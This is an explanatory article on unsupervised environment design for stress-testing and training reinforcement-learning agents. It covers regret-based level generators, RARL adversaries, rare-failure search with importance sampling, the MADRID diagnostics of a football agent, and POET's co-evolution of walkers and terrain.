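# Unsupervised environment design for stress-testing reinforcement-learning agents

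## Agents, levels and the rules for choosing levels

Unsupervised environment design is a family of methods in which an algorithm, rather than a human designer, picks or builds the environments used to train or test a reinforcement-learning agent. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced the name in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). They were responding to the practical difficulty of specifying environments by hand. For example, a developer training a robot to pick objects out of a warehouse bin can easily say what may vary (which objects, where they lie, how they stack) but cannot list every arrangement the robot will meet, let alone say how often each will occur. In their scheme, the developer supplies only the list of things that may vary, and an algorithm fills in the values.

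### The agent and its maze

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule, in practice a neural network, that maps the agent's observations to probabilities over actions. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards in one episode, in which a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly less than one. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

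Dennis and colleagues ran most of their experiments in a grid maze. The grid measures 15 by 15 tiles with a wall around the edge, which leaves 169 tiles free. One holds the agent, one the goal, and up to 50 others hold blocks of wall. An agent that reaches the goal at step $M$, out of $T$ steps allowed, receives a reward of $1 - 0.9 \cdot M/T$, which is nearly 1 for a quick arrival and 0.1 for an arrival at the last step. The agent sees only a patch of 5 by 5 tiles and the direction it faces, so its network needs some form of memory to keep track of where it has been. The standard model for problems with such a partial view is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which consists of the possible states, actions and observations, together with the rules for how states change, what the agent observes and what reward it receives.

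An ordinary POMDP describes one maze. To describe all mazes at once, Dennis and colleagues add a set $\Theta$ of free parameters to the rule for how states change, and call the result an underspecified POMDP, or UPOMDP. Each setting $\theta$ of the parameters gives an ordinary POMDP, which researchers call a level. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) takes the word from research on computer games. In the maze, $\theta$ is the position of the agent, the goal and each block, and the agent does not observe it directly. The original definition also lets the parameters change from step to step, which suits a robot under shifting forces, but a maze needs only one setting per episode. The level space is the set of all levels the generator can produce. Even for the maze, there are more than $10^{40}$ ways to place fifty blocks.

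### Why agents fail on levels they have not seen

Agents often do well on the levels they trained on and badly on others from the same source. The usual measure of this is the generalization gap, the average return on training levels minus the average return on held-out ones. According to *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, an introduction to the field by the research group Agents Lab, closing the gap takes more than 10,000 training levels even in gridworlds and Atari-like games. The post explains that if only one training maze opens with a wall on the agent's left, the agent can learn to recognise that maze from its first observation and follow a route that works there. That route is useless in a new maze that happens to open the same way.

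In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained agents on 200 levels each of several games from ProcGen, a benchmark that generates levels from seeds, and tested them on 100 others. In the game heist, agents trained for 25 million steps reached an average return of 6.94 on the training levels, compared with 3.54 for random play. On the held-out levels, agents trained for 8 million steps did not score detectably better than random play, and the longer training made no difference. The measured gap also depends partly on how the tester has the agent choose actions. In the game miner, agents scored 5.93 on held-out levels when they sampled actions from their own probabilities, but the same networks scored 0.60 when they always took the most likely action. Random play scored 1.17.

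The obvious remedy is to train on more levels, and a simulator can generate an unlimited number by sampling new parameters at random for every episode. This method, called domain randomization, draws levels from a fixed distribution regardless of how the agent performs. It can work well when the parameters are a few physical quantities. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that domain randomization improved results in environments with altered mass, friction or gravity.

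Mazes are harder to produce at random because they depend on how blocks are arranged relative to one another. A straight wall across the grid with one doorway, for example, needs twelve particular tiles to be filled. If fifty blocks are placed at random, the chance of that is below two in ten million. Random placement mostly produces open ground with scattered obstacles, which an agent can cross without learning to search a corridor and turn back. In tests by Dennis and colleagues, agents trained this way coped with unfamiliar numbers of scattered blocks but solved none of their trials in two human-designed mazes. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that, in some environments, a small subset of the parameter settings calls for a much more complex policy than the rest. Uniform sampling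 will seldom select those settings.

Jiang also objects that domain randomization's distribution over levels is arbitrary. Sampling block positions uniformly does not produce a uniform distribution over path lengths, difficulty or anything else a designer might care about; the distribution depends on how somebody happened to write the level-building code. Still, he calls domain randomization a strong baseline in many cases, and Agents Lab write that a well-tuned version usually beats PAIRED, the regret-based method that Dennis and colleagues proposed to replace it. The zero in the hand-made mazes is therefore probably specific to one implementation.

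### Testing a finished agent, or teaching a learning one

A generator that looks for informative levels can be used to train agents or to evaluate them, and papers tend to move between the two uses without distinguishing them. Dennis and colleagues mention environments used to "evaluate and train" policies in their first sentence, and later say they hope such methods will detect troublesome cases before an agent is deployed.

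In testing, the policy is already trained and no longer changes. The generator searches the level space for failures and produces a list of levels for the engineers. One bad failure may be enough to stop a release, whether or not the agent could have learned from it. The failure must be real, though, since an agent that can't reach a goal sealed behind walls isn't at fault.

In training, the agent (called the student in this setting) changes with every level it practises on, so the generator has to choose levels for a student that those levels keep changing. The student also has to be able to learn from each level. If it earns zero on every attempt, nothing distinguishes its better attempts from its worse ones, and it has little left to learn from a level it has already mastered. Most of the algorithms in this field began as training methods. Each of them searches for weak spots, so each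 could also be used to test a frozen student, but evidence that an algorithm works for one use doesn't by itself show that it works for the other. A curriculum that produces a capable student may skip whole regions of the level space where a finished agent fails.

### Three rules for choosing without probabilities

Both jobs need a way to compare policies across many levels when nobody knows which levels will turn up. Decision theorists call this a decision under ignorance, in which the chooser knows what each option would lead to in each circumstance but has no probabilities for the circumstances. They have proposed several rules for making such decisions.

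The oldest rule, which goes back to Laplace, gives every circumstance equal weight and takes the option with the best average outcome. The second is Abraham Wald's maximin, which takes the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, traces it to a 1939 paper in which Wald recommended it to statisticians who decline to assume a prior distribution. Wald later recast the problem as a zero-sum game against Nature, which is close to how a level generator works when it plays the opponent. Leonard Savage proposed the third rule, minimax regret, in 1951. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951), an axiomatic study of such rules, appeared the same year.

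Regret is the return a policy leaves on the table. Write $U_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$. Then

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \theta) = \max_{\pi'} U_\theta(\pi') - U_\theta(\pi).$$

The comparison policy $\pi'$ is chosen separately for each level, so there may be no single policy with zero regret on every level. On an impossible level, even the best policy earns no reward, so every policy has zero regret. The minimax regret policy is the one whose largest regret over all levels is smallest.

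Suppose there are three easy mazes, one hard maze and one maze with the goal walled in. Policy P moves fast over open ground but gets lost in corridors. Policy Q follows walls, which wastes time in the easy mazes but gets it through the hard one. Under the maze's reward, a return of 0.7 means that the agent reached the goal after using a third of its time. This is the highest possible return in the hard maze because the route is long.

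| | Easy 1 | Easy 2 | Easy 3 | Hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return of P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Return of Q | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Best achievable | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Regret of P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Regret of Q | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, P scores higher than Q, 0.60 against 0.56. Maximin ranks them equally because it compares only their lowest scores, and both score 0 in the impossible maze. Minimax regret selects Q, whose largest regret is 0.3, against 0.7 for P.

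Maximin and equal weights both depend heavily on which levels are listed. Removing the impossible maze makes maximin pick Q. Adding a second hard maze just like the first makes equal weights switch to Q, by 0.58 to 0.50, though neither policy has changed. The lecture notes *Decision rules when the agent is ignorant of all probabilities* list the stock objection to Laplace's rule that this second case illustrates, which is that the answer depends on how one happens to divide up the possibilities. Neither change affects minimax regret.

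That rule also has a weakness, described in the same notes. Adding an option nobody would choose can change its result. For example, a policy R might score 1 in the "impossible" maze and 0 in all the others. R is useless, but the best achievable return in that maze is now 1, so P, Q and R all have a largest regret of 1 and the rule no longer prefers Q. The result therefore depends on which returns count as achievable, and that is hard to know outside toy examples.

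Dennis and colleagues give two payoff tables that sharpen the case against the other rules. In the first, one policy scores 0 on both of two levels while another scores 100 and −1. Maximin selects the first policy, which scores 100 points less on one level to avoid losing 1 point on the other. The second table has five levels. A safe policy scores 75 on each, and each of five rivals scores 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth, with a different fifth level for each rival. With equal weights on the levels, each rival averages 80 and the safe policy averages 75. Under any other distribution over levels, the rivals' average scores still have a mean of 80, so at least one rival beats the safe policy. Even if never failing is what matters, then, there are cases where no sampling distribution for domain randomization gives the never-failing policy the highest average.

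### From rules to generators

Laplace's rule corresponds to domain randomization with uniform sampling. Maximin corresponds to a generator that searches for the level where the current policy's return is lowest, and minimax regret to one that searches for the level where its regret is highest. In the five mazes, a return-minimising generator paired with Q always chooses the impossible maze, where Q learns nothing. A regret-maximising generator chooses the hard maze for P, which P needs to practise, and an easy maze for Q, where Q can still get faster. Choosing the impossible maze would never increase the regret it finds, whatever the policy.

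Dennis and colleagues prove that this correspondence holds for any ranking of deterministic policies in a finite UPOMDP that meets two mild conditions. The ranking must never place policy A above policy B if B's worst return is higher than A's best, and it must treat policies with the same certain outcome as equal. Each policy can then be assigned its own distribution over levels so that average return under those distributions reproduces the ranking. The theorem doesn't show how to find the distributions or whether training on them would go well. But it does mean that choosing the generator's objective also sets the standard for what makes a policy good.

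Researchers have not settled what the generator should look for. The lowest return is simple to measure but, as the mazes show, leads to impossible levels. Regret avoids this problem, but *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out that computing it exactly requires the optimal policy for the level, which nobody has in a complex environment. Practical methods therefore use estimates, and *DiscoGen* (2026) distinguishes regret, as the theoretically principled objective, from substitutes justified by experiment. One substitute is learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the student solves the level. It favours levels the student solves about half the time. *TRACED* (2025) describes a method that also scores novelty, based on how unfamiliar the situations a level leads to are to the student. People who test self-driving cars usually look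 for a crash that could plausibly happen on a real road, and some recent systems use a language model to judge which environments are worth trying.

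## Searching for the agent's worst outcome

The simplest generator searches for the level on which the agent gets the lowest return. It needs only that return, which the simulator already computes, while a search based on regret relies on an estimate that can lead it to the wrong levels if it is inaccurate.

Low return may also be what the operator cares about. Suppose a walking robot falls over on ice, and no controller could have kept it upright. Its regret is zero, so a search for high regret skips the ice. The operator would still want to know about the fall, since they can keep the robot indoors. On some tasks, the two searches find the same level. If the best achievable return is the same number $c$ on every level, regret equals $c - U_\theta(\pi)$, so the level with the lowest return also has the highest regret. A designer who can exclude impossible levels, and whose remaining levels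 have similar best achievable returns, therefore loses little by minimising return instead of maximising regret.

### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, built a training method called RARL on this idea. They wanted policies trained in a simulator to keep working when friction or mass differs from the simulated values. They argue that nobody can list everything that might differ, but that each difference acts on the robot like an extra force. Higher friction, for instance, acts like a force at the points of contact, against the direction of motion. A robot that copes with all extra forces should therefore cope with errors in the simulator, including ones nobody thought of.

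There are far too many possible forces to sample them all. Pinto and colleagues wanted to maximise the average return in the worst conditions (the worst tenth, say), called conditional value at risk, because a policy with a good overall average can still fail in many conditions. One way is to sample widely and keep only the worst cases. RARL instead trains a second network, the adversary, to produce bad conditions directly.

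At every time step, both networks observe the robot's state. The student moves the robot's joints, and the adversary pushes on chosen points of its body, such as the feet of a two-legged walker. Whatever reward the student receives, the adversary receives its negative. RARL therefore aims at

$$\max_{\mu} \min_{\nu} R(\mu, \nu),$$

where $\mu$ is the student's policy, $\nu$ is the adversary's and $R$ is the student's expected return. This is Wald's maximin, with the forces as free parameters that change from step to step. Training runs as follows.

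1. Both networks start with random weights.
2. The adversary stays fixed while the student trains against its pushes for a set number of updates.
3. The student stays fixed while the adversary trains to lower the student's return.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, 500 times for most of the robots.

The adversary has to keep learning, because a student that always faced the same adversary could fit its policy to those particular pushes. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the trained adversary learned to push the pole in the direction of travel when the cart is moving and the pole is upright. The cart then has to speed up to stay underneath and may run off the end of its track. A push the other way would do less harm, because the cart could slow down.

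Pinto and colleagues trained 50 RARL policies per task from different random starting points and compared them with policies from ordinary training. With no adversary present at test time, RARL had the higher mean return on all four of the harder tasks. The best single policies were closer together, with RARL's about 7% better on a running robot, 8% better on the walker, and about 1% worse on a swimmer and a one-legged hopper. When the researchers changed the robot's mass or the friction of the ground, RARL's policies lost less of their return. This is decent evidence that forces can stand in for some modelling errors, though every test used the same simulator.

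### When the adversary is too strong

Pinto and colleagues limited the adversary's force. They warn that large forces make learning unstable and that a strong enough adversary can always stop the student from succeeding. If the adversary does this, every level is like the impossible maze, and the student has nothing to learn from.

Dennis and colleagues saw this happen in their maze, where they rewarded a generator for lowering the student's return and let it wall in the goal. Students trained this way solved 5 of 50 trials in one human-designed labyrinth and none in a second maze. The longest routes they learned to complete during training were no longer than under domain randomization, and using a population of generators and students did not help. The same thing happened with a simulated hopping robot once the researchers removed the limit on the adversary's force.

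Most later work keeps the adversary but weakens it. *UACER* (2025) describes a RARL-style method that caps the force in each environment, with the cap tuned by hand to keep the policy from collapsing. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) rewards both players for randomness, partly because the equilibrium of the original game is hard to find when both players are neural networks. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) adjusts the restraint on the adversary during training so that the environments gradually become harder.

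Another option is to limit what the adversary may do. In *Admissable* (2026), it can only remove sensor readings from simulated robots, which have between 11 and 105 of them. The paper measures robustness as the return a robot still earns after losing its most important reading. In *Co-Evolving Complexity*, Hill (2025) gave the adversary an energy budget for designing enemy units that advance on four defenders. The energy needed to create a unit rises faster than its power. After 500 episodes of joint training, the defenders survived for 83 steps on average, compared with 19 when both sides acted at random. They also spread out to cover several threats in 92.6% of episodes, while defenders trained against a random attacker did so in only 13.2%. Hill's scoring probably helped as well as the budget, because it counts how long the defenders survive, so a team that loses every game still scores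 higher for lasting longer. His results show that learning continued, but a count of tactics is weak evidence that the defenders would hold out against an unfamiliar attacker.

To set any of these limits, a designer must decide how much adversity is reasonable. That is much easier than listing every environment, but it brings back some of the manual specification that the adversary was supposed to replace.

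### Finding rare failures in a finished agent

After training, impossible levels can no longer stall the student. They can still waste the tester's time, but a tester can often rule them out in advance. The harder problem in testing is that good agents rarely fail.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company that considers one crash bad enough to outweigh 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company needs to know that its car crashes less than once per 100 million miles, and finding out by ordinary driving would take at least that many miles. In general, if an agent fails with probability $p$ per episode, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ random episodes is $(1-p)^n$. After $1/p$ episodes, this chance is still about 37%. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs about $3/p$ episodes.

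The researchers tested agents in two simulators. In the first, an agent drives a car around randomly generated tracks, and a failure is any collision with a wall. In the second, a humanoid body starts from a standing pose and has to stay up. The poses came from recordings of another agent, and they discarded the recordings that ended in a fall, so a controller could stay standing from every pose. A typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Its training had taken fewer than 300,000 episodes, so a random test as long as training would have about a 7% chance of finding no failures.

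The search is hard to guide because each episode shows only whether the agent fell, and almost every result is the same. Uesato and colleagues therefore used earlier versions of the agent, which fell much more often. The training process had already recorded where each episode started and how it ended. They trained a network on these records to predict the probability of failure, given the starting level, how far training had progressed and how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions. They left out the earliest part of training, when the agent failed very often.

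To search for a failure, the tester draws many levels at random (1,000 for driving, 10,000 for the humanoid), picks the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and runs the finished agent only on that level. If the agent succeeds, the tester draws a new batch. The median search for the humanoid took 33 episodes.

| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| First failure, random levels | 1,000 | 110,000 |
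| First failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Failure rate within a factor of 3, random levels | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Failure rate within a factor of 3, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows show the median over five agents, and the last two show what it took to get within a factor of three 95% of the time. The humanoid search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, or to 76 minutes including training the predictor.

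The method assumes that the finished agent fails on the same kinds of levels as its weaker versions, though not necessarily as often. Suppose the probability of failure is a product $g(x)\,h(a)$, where $g$ depends on the level and $h$ on the version of the agent. A predictor that learns $g$ from weak versions but gets $h$ badly wrong will still rank the levels correctly, and the search uses only the ranking. But if late training removes the old failures and introduces a new kind, the predictor has no examples of it, and Uesato and colleagues concede that their approach is then insufficient. Their simplest comparison, which replayed the levels that had caused failures during training, gave a hint of this problem. For one humanoid agent, none of the recorded levels caused a fall any more, although the agent still fell from other poses.

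*DreamTest* (2026) develops the same idea and examines this weakness more closely. It also learns from the training log, but uses every observation, action and reward to build a model that predicts how an episode would unfold. A search algorithm then looks for levels where the model predicts failure, usually starting from recorded failures. Starting there makes it easy to overstate success, because the search may just return the failures it started from, and a level that defeated an early version of the agent may be harmless to the final one. The evaluation therefore reruns each level with the final agent and counts only new failures. By that count, the best versions of the method still found more failures on average across three benchmarks.

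### From failures to a failure rate

A targeted search distorts the apparent failure rate, since it runs the agent on exactly the levels where failure is likely. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of level $x$ under the ordinary distribution, $q(x)$ the probability with which the tester draws it, and $c_t$ equal to 1 if the agent fails in episode $t$ and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate after $n$ episodes is

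$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\, c_t .$$

To see why this works, let $f(x)$ be the agent's true probability of failure on level $x$. The expected value of each term is

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,f(x),$$

which is the true failure rate. The tester's choice of $q$ cancels out, provided that $q$ is above zero wherever the agent can fail.

Suppose one track in 1,000 has a hairpin bend, and the agent crashes on a tenth of the hairpin tracks and never on the others. Its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 random episodes would probably contain no crash. A tester who draws hairpin tracks half the time gets about 500 of them in 1,000 episodes, and about 50 crashes. The raw crash rate is then 5%, which is 500 times too high. Weighting each crash by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 corrects this, giving an estimate of 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

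Uesato and colleagues use their predictor to choose $q$. They draw a level from the ordinary distribution and keep it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability. A level predicted to be 100 times as likely to cause a failure therefore gets 10 times as many trials. They prove that this gives the most precise estimate possible if the predictions are right. Wrong predictions make the estimate less precise, but it remains unbiased as long as no prediction is zero.

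Even so, a single test can be badly wrong when the predictor misses a type of failure. Suppose that another 1 in 1,000 tracks has an awkward double bend, where the agent also crashes a tenth of the time, so that the true crash rate is 2 in 10,000. The predictor has missed this, and the tester draws such tracks only once in 10,000 episodes. A test of 1,000 episodes then has about a 99% chance of including no crash on a double bend, in which case the estimate is near 1 in 10,000, half the true rate. In the remaining 1% of tests, a crash with a weight of 10 raises the estimate to around 1 in 100, fifty times too high. The average over many such tests is exactly right, but a company normally runs only one.

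The standard precaution is to draw some of the levels from the ordinary distribution. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this to estimate rare error rates in language models, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does it to bound the failure probability of a controlled system. If half the draws are ordinary, no weight can exceed 2, which rules out the wild overestimates. But the tester still finds the double bend only about half as fast as random testing would.

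Uesato and colleagues argue that the predictor did not miss an important group of failures, because their estimates would then have been erratic, and they were not. This is a good argument, but they could check it only because they had run 20 million random humanoid episodes to measure the true failure rate. A developer who needs the method would not have the resources to run that many.

Even with this limitation, a failure rate is useful for choosing between agents. Uesato and colleagues tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, taken from different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them. Using the weighted estimates, they picked a version that failed less than a third as often as a random pick from those 36. They also found that reliability did not rise steadily during training, so a developer who takes the last version may get one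 of the less reliable ones.

### A catalogue of football mistakes

Some testers would rather have a wide variety of failures than a failure rate. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) present a method for finding them, MADRID, in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*. They applied it to TiZero, which had learned to play simulated eleven-a-side football over 45 days of training. A level here is a set of starting positions for the ball and the 20 outfield players, and play runs for 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full match.

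Many starting positions are bad for any team, so a low return does not necessarily mean that TiZero played badly. MADRID therefore estimates regret, using 51 reference policies: 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three simple bots that come with the game. The score is 1 for a goal, −1 for conceding one and 0 otherwise. For each position, MADRID has a reference policy play against TiZero, then has TiZero play against itself, and subtracts the second score from the first. A positive result means that the reference policy did better than TiZero from the same position. The true regret could be larger, since the best possible policy might do better than any of the 51.

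To get variety, MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells and groups positions by which cell the ball is in. It keeps the worst position found for each combination of cell and reference policy, in an archive with 8,160 places. At each step, MADRID takes a stored position, shifts the players and the ball slightly at random, and measures the regret of the result. The new position replaces the one in its cell if its regret is higher. A version that filled the same archive with fresh random positions, instead of editing stored ones, did as well at first but then fell behind.

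On about 90% of the archived levels, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero, and on about 70% the weaker policy scored. Some of TiZero's mistakes were basic, such as often passing to players who were clearly offside and sometimes shooting into its own goal under no pressure. Its players always sprint and tend to block rather than tackle, so an opponent could walk the ball past three defenders. It also shot from narrow angles and failed to pass to better-placed teammates, though even the simple bots made those passes. Some archived levels are probably there by luck, because each estimate averages only four repetitions of a game that involves a lot of chance, and the archive keeps the highest estimates.

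The 70% applies only to levels that the search kept because TiZero did badly on them, so it is not the rate at which weaker teams score against TiZero in general. On random positions, TiZero was slightly better than the reference policies on average. Each archived level shows that a failure exists and lets an engineer replay it, and the collection helps to sort failures into types. But the list may be long only because the search was long, and many entries may have the same cause. A tester cannot reweight the list afterwards either, because the formula needs $q(x)$, the probability that a chain of random edits would arrive at a particular position, and nobody knows it. To find out how often TiZero passes to an offside player, a tester would have to sample positions from real matches.

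Even a properly weighted rate depends on the distribution the tester chose for $p(x)$. Uesato and colleagues estimated how often a car crashes on tracks from a particular track generator, which is not a forecast for any road. (Adaptive stress testing, a method common in traffic simulation, builds the likelihood of events into the search itself.)

### Recent tests with learned adversaries

The methods above choose where an episode starts, but a learned adversary that acts throughout the episode can find other weaknesses. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) trains adversaries to falsify the sensor readings sent to a wind farm's controller. An expert-designed controller did very well with clean readings, but in four of the adversarial cases the farm produced about as much power as one that did not steer its turbines. The strongest adversary against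 this controller came from self-play.

The same experiments alternated between training controllers and training new adversaries, as in RARL, to harden the controllers. The controller from the sixth round could no longer handle procedurally generated errors, and the one from the ninth could no longer handle clean readings. Training against the latest attack had made both worse under ordinary conditions. A tester who ran each controller only against its latest adversary would have missed this.

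The failures can also be used for training, where it again matters whether levels are solvable. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) describes a system for agents that navigate to a target object. The system first finds the feature of an environment that most clearly separates the agent's failures from its successes, such as the share of the route the agent has to travel before the target comes into view. It then builds new environments with that feature by moving the object, the starting point or the walls. Before training on them, it runs the current agent in each one and keeps only those that are hard but still solvable for the agent.

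## POET: evolving environments and agents together

The generators described so far mostly optimize one fixed objective, usually minimizing the agent's return. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) doubt that any fixed objective can keep agents learning for long. The skills an agent needs on the way to a hard task often look unrelated to that task, so nobody can plan the route in advance. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with microwave ovens, which came out of research on radar rather than on heating food. If useful steps are this hard to predict, a generator should collect many different levels and keep checking whether a skill learned on one helps on another.

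An older algorithm, novelty search, gives this view some support. It selects agents only for behaving differently from earlier ones, and it has found agents that can get through mazes where heading straight for the goal leads to a dead end. However, POET can't guarantee that it will reach any particular level a developer has in mind, a limitation Wang and colleagues accept.

### One run, step by step

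The agents are simulated two-legged walkers that cross an obstacle course from left to right. Each walker's network receives 24 numbers, ten of which are distance readings, and controls four joints. The walker earns reward for moving forward, minus small penalties for tilting and effort. A fall subtracts 100 points and ends the episode. A walker solves a level if it reaches the far end with a score of at least 230. The free parameters of a level are the roughness of the ground, the number of steps in a staircase, and the ranges from which the simulator draws stump heights, gap widths and step heights. A stored random seed fixes the exact layout.

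1. POET starts with a single pair, consisting of a flat level and an agent with random weights.
2. Each agent trains on its own level.
3. At intervals, POET picks levels whose agents score at least 200 and makes 512 altered copies of them. One change might raise the limit on gap width by 0.4. Each new level comes with a copy of its parent's agent.
4. POET discards every new level on which this agent scores below 50 or above 300.
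5. It ranks the remaining levels by novelty.
6. Working down the ranking, it tries all current agents on each new level, keeps the best one there, and checks the limits of 50 and 300 again. It stops when it has admitted its quota. If there are then more than 20 active levels, the oldest retire to an archive.
7. At intervals, POET also tries every agent on every other active level, and a visitor that beats the resident agent replaces it.

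Steps 2 to 7 repeat for thousands of iterations. The training in step 2 uses evolution strategies, which improve a network by random variation. If $\theta$ now stands for the network's weights, the algorithm makes $n = 512$ copies, adds random noise $\sigma\epsilon_i$ to each, and measures each copy's score $E$. It then moves the weights in the direction

$$\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E(\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i ,$$

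so that noise which led to a high score counts for more. In the transfer tests of steps 6 and 7, POET tries each visiting agent twice, once unchanged and once after a single training step on the new level.

The limits in step 4 serve the same purpose as the cap on the adversary's force in RARL. An earlier algorithm kept a new maze only if some current agent could already solve it. POET also keeps levels that an agent can only partly complete, because training might take the agent further. An impossible level can pass these limits if its uncrossable gap comes late in the course, but it produces no further levels unless its agent reaches a score of 200.

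Novelty in step 5 is the average distance between a level's parameters and those of its five nearest neighbours among all active and archived levels. Wang and colleagues describe this step inconsistently. They rank levels by novelty in their pseudocode, but say that in the walker experiments they admitted the lowest-scoring levels first when too many passed. This makes it hard to tell how much novelty contributed to the results.

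### What the walkers learned

The first experiment tested whether POET's levels were hard to solve without POET. Wang and colleagues took five levels POET had created and solved, and trained new agents directly on each with the same evolution strategies. The levels had wide gaps, rugged hills, high stumps, a staircase of very large steps, and a mixture of gaps and stumps on rough ground. The best of five attempts on each level scored between 13.6 and 39.6, far below the 230 required to solve it. The agents had learned to walk up to a difficult obstacle and stand still, which avoids the penalty for falling.

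A harder comparison used a hand-built curriculum. The agent started on flat ground, and each time it scored well enough, the obstacles grew by a small step towards those of the target level. The agent received as many training steps as POET had spent on the target level and the levels it descended from. The researchers graded target levels by how many of three thresholds for stump height, gap width and roughness they exceeded. Agents trained on the curriculum often solved levels that exceeded one threshold but failed on those that exceeded two or three.

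These comparisons favour POET in two ways. Every target was a level POET had already solved, so the comparisons could not include a level that direct training could solve and POET could not. The curriculum's compute budget also did not count what POET used to train the rest of its population, and a full run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. The results are good evidence that POET can produce skills that simpler training misses, but a developer with one target in mind would need more compute to get them than the comparisons suggest.

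In 2020, Wang and colleagues tested whether evolution strategies were simply a weak way to train walkers by adding PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to the comparison. They took 15 targets from the early, middle and late stages of five runs. Both algorithms could solve early targets directly, but neither could solve the late ones.

Transfer seems to account for much of POET's success. In one case, an agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET copied it to a level with small stumps, where it kept stumbling and eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then transferred this agent back to the flat level, where it went on to score 349, compared with 309 for the original crouching agent after the same amount of training. When Wang and colleagues switched transfer off for three runs, POET solved no levels that passed all three thresholds.

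The original runs probably made far more transfers than they needed. About half of the roughly 19,000 replacement attempts per run succeeded, but scores vary by chance, and an incoming agent had to beat the current agent only once. Enhanced POET requires the incoming agent to beat the best of the current agent's last five scores, both before and after the incoming agent's training step. This cut the replacement rate from 50% to 22%, and POET still solved levels of the same difficulty and variety, with about 20% less computation.

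### A measure of novelty for any domain

Measuring novelty by parameters requires someone to choose parameters that matter, and levels with very different parameters can still require the same skill. Wang and colleagues therefore compare levels by how the agents rank on them. They run every active and archived agent on each level, clip extremely low or high scores, and replace the scores with ranks scaled from −0.5 to 0.5. The distance between two levels is the Euclidean distance between their lists of ranks.

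Suppose there are three agents: a fast walker, an average one, and one that wastes energy by holding a leg in the air. On flat ground, their ranks are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. A gentle slope that leaves the order unchanged is at distance 0 from flat ground, even if its parameters are very different. High stumps might reverse the order, because the raised leg clears them. The distance from flat ground would then be $\sqrt{1^2 + 0^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.4$.

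On the original terrain, this measure produced levels as varied and difficult as the hand-made one, but needed 82% more computation. Unlike the hand-made measure, it works where no obvious set of parameters exists. Enhanced POET generates its terrain with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground. Mutations can make the network more complex, and in principle it can draw any landscape.

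To measure progress, Wang and colleagues count the levels that were neither too easy nor too hard for any agent so far and that POET later solved. In the original version, this count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. In Enhanced POET, it was still rising at 60,000, though a little more slowly after 30,000. The two versions differ in terrain, novelty measure and transfer rule, and the researchers attribute the earlier stall to the limited terrain. The comparison therefore shows the value of a larger space of levels more clearly than the value of the new novelty measure.

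### Objections from the PAIRED researchers

Dennis and colleagues criticize POET because it relies on hand-set score thresholds and wastes computation on levels it then discards, and because its developers did not test whether its agents perform better on unseen levels.

The first criticism is correct, and Enhanced POET only partly resolves it. The new novelty measure removes one hand-made component, but the limits of 50 and 300 are in units of the walker's reward, so a developer would have to find new limits for another task.

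The second criticism is weaker, at least for the original POET. If each of 512 new levels takes one episode to screen, screening takes a twentieth as many episodes as a single training iteration, in which 20 agents each need 512. Transfer takes many more. Giving 19 visiting agents a training step on each of 20 levels takes about 195,000 episodes, which is why Enhanced POET gives the step only to visitors that have already beaten the resident agent. The criticism applies more strongly to Enhanced POET's novelty measure, which has to run every agent on each candidate level.

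The third and most serious criticism is that POET's agents don't generalize well. In the closest thing to a test of this, Wang and colleagues ran 80 agents on one another's levels. Most agents did poorly on levels created much later than their own, as expected, but they also had limited success on earlier ones. The researchers conclude that POET produces specialists. POET aims for a collection of solved levels rather than one agent that can handle all of them, but a developer who wants a single robust agent would still have to combine the specialists or train a new one.

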